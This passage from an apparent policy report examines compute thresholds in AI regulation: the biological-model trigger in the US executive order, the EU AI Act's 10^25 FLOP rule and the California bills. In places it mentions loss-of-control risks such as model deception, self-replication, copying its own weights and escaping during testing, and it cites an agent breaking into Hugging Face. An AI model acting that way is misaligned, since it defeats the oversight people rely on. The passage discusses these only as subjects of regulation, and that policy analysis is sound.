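The other likely reason is the kind of harm involved. People usually worry that chatbots might help novices make a known pathogen. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that sent comments to NIST on the order, warned that specialised design tools could also raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people develop agents more dangerous than natural ones. Halstead argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

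The lower threshold is hard to reconcile with section 3(k), which required broad training data and a wide range of uses. A model trained only on protein data arguably meets neither requirement. It is also clearly not an AGI, since it cannot answer a question in English. By including such models, the drafters in effect accepted that a model can be dangerous without being general.

### Models above 10^23

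Soon after the order, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred models and found one above the new trigger, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained this protein model, which has 100 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. The usual 6ND formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the trigger. Since the only known model above it came from China, the American reporting duty may not have applied to any biological model at first.

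That looked likely to change quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, the successors of most of those dozen models would pass 10^23 within about a year. With more data, Epoch AI later found that growth had slowed around 2021 and 2022. Compute was then growing about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year for the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold.

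Two later models are clearly above the trigger. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, reported using 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train its largest version. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained the larger version of its DNA model Evo 2 with 40 billion parameters on about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

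That is 22 times the biological trigger but about a forty-fifth of the general one. With xTrimoPGLM-100B, these make at least three biological models above 10^23 FLOP. The full number is unknown and probably higher. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a newer survey, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, but it has compute estimates for only a small subset and doesn't count how many exceed 10^23 FLOP. Those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP.

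The order's wording may also have excluded many developers of these models. It required only "companies" to report models, but required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report computing clusters. According to Epoch AI, universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. A university or a non-profit such as the Arc Institute could have argued that it did not have to report its models.

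If the duty had applied to laboratories, it would have burdened them more than the general trigger burdened technology companies. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a well-funded laboratory can afford. It also counts 81 models above that level by April 2024, most of them language models. A 10^23 trigger for all models would have covered dozens of ordinary chatbots, so the drafters needed to limit it to models trained on biological data to keep it manageable.

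### Whether compute tracks danger in biology

Some evidence suggests that scale helps. Epoch AI reported in its first survey that protein language models had benefited greatly from more parameters and compute, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models such as Meta's ESM2-15B on most benchmarks. Evo 2, the largest of the three by compute, can predict the effects of mutations and generate DNA at scales from single molecules to whole genomes, for all kinds of organisms.

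But the connection is looser than for chatbots. In its newer survey, Epoch AI concluded that compute does not appear to be the main bottleneck for biological models and might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The availability and quality of data seem to limit progress more. Compute is also a poor way to compare different kinds of tools. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised protein models, so the language models reach a single threshold first. That would make sense only if they were also more dangerous, which nobody has shown.

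A biosecurity official probably cares more about a model's training data than about the amount of compute used to train it. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data to make the models less useful for work on them. Leaving them out barely changes the operation count. Viruses account for about 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, so removing them all would lower the compute for one pass through it by roughly 2 percent. Two models could therefore have almost the same FLOP count but very different abilities with dangerous viruses.

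Leaving data out is also a fragile safeguard when anyone can download the model. Epoch AI points out that others can restore the ability by training an open-weight model further on the kind of data that was left out. About a fifth of the models in its newer survey are adaptations of existing ones, most often of Meta's ESM-2 family, so adapting models is already routine for legitimate purposes.

Few developers of biological models take any precautions. In Epoch AI's newer survey, 95 percent of frontier language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models. Many of those other models pose little risk, and Epoch AI did not assess how well any of the safeguards work. Still, the gap somewhat supports the drafters' decision to ask about biological models separately. Officials would have learned from reports on red-team tests and security which developers had considered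 misuse at all, even if the 10^23 threshold was a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

### The word "primarily"

The lower threshold also depended on the share of biological data in training, but the drafters did not say how to measure it. A natural reading is that more than half of the tokens must be biological sequences. Epoch AI gave the example of Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model for science trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its data included protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply to it.

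The gap grows with the size of the model. The public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences when Epoch AI surveyed them. At an average of 200 amino acids each and one token per amino acid, that is about 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens, so even if its developer included every known protein, the biological share would be only about 14 percent. The developer would not have had to report the model, even though its training would have used more protein data than xTrimoPGLM-100B's and roughly 1.4 × 10^24 operations on proteins, fourteen times the biological trigger.

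Officials could have closed this gap by counting only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total. But that rule would have covered many general models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the rumoured figure for GPT-4, would have reached the 10^23 threshold if biological sequences made up half a percent of its tokens.

The term "sequence data" also limits which models the lower threshold covers. Epoch AI lists the design of small molecules, such as drugs, as one of the two largest categories of biological AI. Developers often train tools for this work on databases of chemical compounds, which are not biological sequences. A tool trained this way could have used up to 10^26 operations without triggering a report.

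### Evidence on general models

The case for a separate biological trigger would be weaker if general models were already the greater danger, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

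Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and tended to get further through the steps of each one. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely,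 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but is compatible with a modest one.

Models have improved since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the company treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns making weapons that already exist. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, partly because its failures limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts. It released the model with expanded biological safeguards. This classification is compatible with the trial's results because the trial tested older models and counted what novices achieved by hand, whereas Anthropic was deciding how cautiously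 to treat a newer model.

The concern also extends beyond novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". People with training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest many of their participants could not do.

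On this evidence, general models can pose some of the danger that the 10^23 trigger was meant to address. They can also operate specialised biological tools, as the research agents in Epoch AI's newer survey do. A developer could build such an agent from a language model and a protein model that are each below their respective triggers, and neither operation count would then indicate what the combination can do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of adding such tools.

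### After the order

The lower threshold lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. Evo 2 fits that category poorly because it works only with DNA and its training compute is about a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

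More recent proposals rely on what a tool can do. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (RAND, 2026), Berke, Haydon and colleagues find that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. They propose "if-then" rules, under which a tool that gains a specified hazardous ability would trigger a policy response officials had prepared in advance. This avoids the guesswork in the 10^23 threshold, but someone has to test the tools, and only 2.3 percent of the models in Epoch AI's newer survey came with any risk-related evaluation. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues make separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools. Addressing data separately fits the evidence that data limits these models more than compute does.

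Another of the order's biological measures has lasted better. Section 4.4 required the White House science office to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy from suppliers that follow it. Suppliers can check an order without knowing which model, if any, helped design the sequence, so screening does not depend on a compute figure or on the meaning of "primarily". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes continued action on screening across administrations, with support from both parties and the industry. It also lists obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and the difficulty of keeping the rules up to date as the technology changes.

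## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is a statute, so no single official can revoke it the way President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. It also goes further than the order by requiring companies to test their most advanced models and reduce the risks, and by allowing fines for those that don't. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office.

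Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that places such a model on the EU market, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most providers must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must also look for large-scale dangers and address them.

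### The definitions in Article 3

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition mentions large datasets and self-supervision as typical features but doesn't require them, and it sets no minimum number of parameters. A very general model trained in an entirely new way could therefore qualify, whereas it might have fallen outside the American definition of a dual-use foundation model.

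The upper category depends on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model.

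The Act identifies models with systemic risk by comparing them with other models, so regulators can apply the category without deciding whether any model has reached human level, the usual standard for AGI. An AGI would almost certainly qualify when it first appeared, but the best chatbots of 2023 also qualified, and few people would call them AGI.

The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so its standard also rises as those models improve. Suppose the best model in the world can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Two years later, a dozen better models exist. The old model may no longer have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense, although it can do everything it could do before. The Commission accepted in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that the models in the category may change with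 the state of the art and as society adapts to more advanced models.

Adaptation is a reasonable ground for dropping some older models. If software companies have used newer models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, an old model is less useful to attackers. But defences don't always keep up, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen would remain dangerous until there was good protection against that pathogen.

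The definition also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced". Read strictly, it would exclude a model slightly behind the leaders. The 10^25 threshold makes the definition easier to apply, but it does not automatically rise as the most advanced models improve.

### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

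A presumption is weaker than a definition because the provider can dispute it. In principle, a model below the threshold can also meet the condition if it has high-impact capabilities. In practice, the threshold matters more than the wording suggests, because the European Commission states in its FAQ that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model. A provider with a very capable model below the threshold can therefore wait for the Commission to designate it.

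Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins. At the speed Meta reported, Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into a 67-day run. If the rule had applied, the two weeks would have started earlier, because Meta could have calculated the total from its planned number of parameters and tokens.

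When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. It generally doesn't accept evidence of good safeguards, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards in much the same way. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission agrees.

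Providers could come to use this procedure much more often than the word "exceptionally" suggests. When legislators agreed on the Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP was almost certainly one of the best in the world. Once leading developers use more than ten times as much compute, many providers just above the threshold will have a good argument that their models are behind the best ones.

For models below the threshold, the Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or in response to a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its dataset, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high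 impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

Designation can take into account factors that a FLOP count misses. According to the Commission, autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which may matter for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But officials have to investigate models one at a time, often without a notification to alert them. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

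### Duties and penalties

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion. The Commission interprets serious incidents to include a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

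Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the documentation rules, but if a model presents systemic risk, its provider loses the exemption and must also meet the duties in Article 55. The EU's approach differs from the Biden administration's export rule, which left open-weight models uncontrolled. It is also harder to carry out, because a provider can't recall published weights if it later discovers a danger.

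Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission says in a note on its enforcement powers that it can also demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

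A developer whose model is wrongly caught by the EU threshold must keep testing the model, securing it and reporting incidents, at least until the Commission accepts a rebuttal, whereas a false positive under the American order meant some paperwork. But the Act doesn't require a licence to train or release a model, so it is closer to Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter than the American export rule was.

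### Loss of control in the recitals and the Code of Practice

The articles that classify models don't mention AGI or loss of control. Those worries appear in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law and help courts interpret it. Recital 110 lists risks identified in international discussions, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination, so the Act treats loss of control as one systemic risk among many.

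The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives more detail on how companies can comply with the Act. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply, or they can prove it in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

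The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomous work on improving AI. Signatories must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, assess the model against it, and use the result to decide whether to continue developing or selling the model.

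This part of the Code is probably the closest that EU rules come to regulating AGI. It relies on assessments of what a model can do and tends to do, and the FLOP count only determines which providers have to make them. A model below 10^25 FLOP that was unusually good at deceiving its overseers would not be covered unless the Commission designated it.

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

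### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its intended use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. That approach became awkward after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the system had no single intended use. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all developers of foundation models, without a compute threshold.

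That autumn, Parliament and the national governments discussed stricter rules for only the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, hoped to compete with the American developers. A high threshold offered a compromise because it allowed binding safety duties but exempted most European models at first.

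The negotiators settled on 10^25 in the final talks of December 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed an order that used 10^26. The Commission said that month that the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which Google announced on the day the final talks began. The European threshold was therefore at the level of the most advanced models of the time, and the American one was above that level.

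The threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes sense as a way to select particular models, but no public calculation shows that models become dangerous at that level. When the Act was agreed, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered weaker models such as Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had made freely available and which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the usual formula.

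Legislators expected the threshold to change. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capabilities at the time the Act entered into force. Under the same recital, later thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Article 51 says the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation, though Parliament or the national governments can still object.

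### What the 2025 guidelines count

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In July, the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the law and do not bind the courts, but a provider that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

The guidelines use a second threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for the broad category of general-purpose models. A model normally falls into this category if its training exceeded that amount and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission considers this amount of compute typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, such a model would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

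The threshold of 10^23 FLOP happens to equal the American trigger for biological models, but the EU uses it as a rough indication of generality, which remains the actual test. Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it doesn't meet the condition about language and images because it generates DNA. The Commission also excludes large models that are too narrow, such as one that can only transcribe speech, and can include a model below the threshold if it is general enough.

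The upper threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, this includes compute used for every activity meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training. The Act's approach counts more of the work that makes a modern model capable, but it requires more bookkeeping. Providers can estimate the total from the model's design, for example with the 6ND formula, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

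Synthetic data is text or other material that a computer program, often another model, produces for training. The compute spent producing it counts unless the data is publicly accessible. Take a developer that trains a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which it generated privately with a model of 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, because it involves no backward pass:

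Training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Synthetic data: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

The synthetic data brings the model just above the threshold. If the same data had been publicly available, the total would have been 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not have applied, although the finished model would have been identical. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count in either case, which leaves a substantial gap because much of the smaller model's ability may come from the larger one.

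### Modified models and new versions

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model someone else has trained becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than one-third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that a company fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens:

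6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.06 percent of the original compute. The company would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens to pass one-third. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, it would use one-third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

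The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The test works reasonably well for deciding who should write the documentation, since it would be excessive to treat every company that customises a chatbot as a model developer. It is a poor test of danger because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which could greatly increase the risk while using far less compute than the threshold.

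A model can also cross the main threshold when more than one developer trains it. If one developer released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another added 2.9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. But the second developer would have used slightly less than one-third of the original compute, so it would not normally become the provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned in 2023 about this kind of sequential training by different developers.

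When a provider changes its own model, however, the Commission treats all versions that the provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if they are sold under different names. Compute used in later training counts toward the total, so a model can pass 10^25 FLOP after its first release.

This reading also affects deadlines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission concedes that a new release may benefit from this delay if it is based on an older pre-training run. Outsiders often can't check whether it is, because the relevant technical details may be secret.

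### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. That is close to the April count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning. Published forecasts differ more:

| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, count | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
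| Epoch AI, count | June 2025 | more than 30 | – |
| Epoch AI, forecast | start of 2027 | – | around 30 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | – | more than 200 |

Some of the difference comes from what each group counts. Epoch AI's forecast covers only "notable" models, which meet its criteria for importance, and extends past trends in their number and size. Kumar and Manning forecast a broader set of foundation models by estimating how much training compute will be available and how developers will divide it among models. Their ranges are 90 percent intervals, and a threefold spread over less than four years shows how uncertain such forecasts are. Developers often keep their compute secret, so even counts of existing models include estimates.

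None of these figures is a count of models with systemic risk in the legal sense. Public lists may include several versions that the Commission would treat as one model, and may miss a model that exceeds the threshold only because of the compute used to generate private synthetic data. They also include models not offered in the EU. The number of companies is probably a better guide to the burden on regulators, because a provider can reuse much of its testing and security across its models.

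The upward trend is clear despite these differences. Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had to comply but the Commission could not fine them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed some rules for high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office had been discussing compliance privately with providers and planned to continue, using its new powers when discussion was not enough.

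The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. It must therefore have had a working idea of which companies those were.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not name any such models, mention a list, or report any designations. Some secondary reports described designations in May 2026, but the Commission has not confirmed them in its own accounts of enforcement. Many models may be in the category even if the Commission has designated none,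 because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP enters it without a separate decision.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission designated ChatGPT under another law, the Digital Services Act, on 31 August. This has added to the confusion, but that law's threshold is a number of users, so the designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not depend on the compute or capabilities of the models behind it.

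It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that a company has not released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the first information requests, argues that the Act has a structural gap. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. The question became urgent after an agent using two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

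The gap is narrower than those definitions suggest. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product offered to others in the EU or affects people's rights there. Providers must also assess risks from development, and must notify the Commission before training is complete if they know that the model will pass the threshold. These rules make it hard to argue that a model on its way to release is entirely outside the Act. It is easier to argue this about a model that a company tests but never releases, and leaving such models out is a serious omission if the main worry is loss of control. The most capable models exist inside a company before anyone else can use them, and a model that escaped during testing might never have been placed on the market.

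### Whether to raise the threshold

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to a change. As of 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

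The legal argument for raising the threshold is fairly strong. The Act's upper category is meant for the most advanced models, and training with 10^25 FLOP no longer shows that a model is one of them. If leading developers use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model just above the threshold was trained with about one-fiftieth as much compute. Article 51 also requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and a threshold that covers hundreds of models would hardly do that.

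Limited staffing is also a practical argument for a higher threshold. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. But officials can do that without raising the threshold, by investigating those providers first and leaving the others with routine duties.

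The best reason not to raise the threshold is that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If it was sensible in 2023 to start checking for danger at 10^25 floating-point operations, it should be more so now, because models trained with that much compute should be more dangerous. Some smaller models already perform as well as larger ones. On this reasoning, the Commission should lower the threshold or leave it where it is.

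Article 51 gives both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold, but these can justify moving it in opposite directions, as they did for the American threshold. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, which favours a higher number and is mostly supported by the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, or to limit danger, which favours a lower number and fits better with the Act's concern about weapons and loss of control.

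A relative threshold such as the one Kumar and Manning studied would keep the number of covered models manageable and match the Act's definition better. But developers would need to know the size of the largest training run, which is often secret, and a competitor's new model could suddenly change their duties. The Commission could avoid these problems by publishing a new figure every year. A relative threshold would still release older models from the rules because better ones existed, whether or not the older models had become safer.

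The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has published work on judging models by their generality and reach, and on identifying modified models by changes in their behaviour. Measures like these could help officials decide whether to accept a provider's rebuttal or designate a model as having systemic risk, but they can't be used before training, when there is no model to test. The Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 by delegated act.

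For now, the case for keeping the 10^25 threshold seems somewhat stronger, provided the Commission handles rebuttals quickly. A higher threshold would spare some companies unnecessary work, but officials would lose automatic notice of every model between the old threshold and the new one, and would have to find the dangerous ones themselves. A provider with a harmless model can already ask to leave the category. But the duties apply while the provider waits, so a slow decision would impose most of the burden that critics of the threshold want to avoid.

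## Thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

By the summer of 2025, no federal rule used the threshold of 10^26 operations, but state legislators had already copied it into their bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in these bills to Executive Order 14110. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the 10^26 threshold, and South Korea has adopted it too. Because the states put the threshold in statutes, it should last longer there than it did at the federal level.

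### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went to the governor in 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. The developer would have had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, follow a written safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of certain kinds of damage worth $500 million or more. It copied the threshold for models and the definition of a large computing cluster from President Biden's order, but its duties went far beyond the reports that the order had required.

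Because a model had to pass both tests, the bill's real threshold depended on the price of computing:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

If 10^26 operations cost $250 million, $100 million buys only 4 × 10^25, so any model above the operation threshold is also above the cost threshold. If the price falls to a quarter of that, $100 million buys 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and a model must exceed that count to be covered. The amount of computing needed for coverage would therefore have risen as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the operation threshold but not the dollar threshold, so a model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the bill however low the agency set the count.

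Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those limits, the original developer remained responsible, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's summary. But the bill counted a copy with a small amount of fine-tuning as a "derivative" only if that fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since inexpensive fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

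Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his veto message. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was handling sensitive data or making critical decisions.

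Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Supporters saw sparing small developers as the purpose of the thresholds. Mowshowitz opens his guide by assuring readers that the bill does not apply to them unless they spend $100 million training a model, spend $10 million fine-tuning one that size, or rent out a very large cluster.

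The supporters seem to have the better argument about small models. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, that is a reason to regulate small models too, but the veto left both unregulated. Newsom's argument about use is stronger for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how an employer uses the model. It is weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. The threshold was probably not the main obstacle, since Newsom signed a bill a year later with the same operation count and much lighter duties.

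### The June 2025 advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, published its final report in June 2025. The report sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as compute or money), the model's performance (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), or its impact (such as how many businesses use it).

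In general, the group advised choosing the measure that fits the rule's purpose. A law to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, while a law against misuse should be based on tests of the abilities that people might misuse. But the best-fitting measure may come too late, because test results are available only after the model is finished, and user numbers only after its release. A duty to handle training data carefully is of little use if the developer learns only after using the data that the duty applies.

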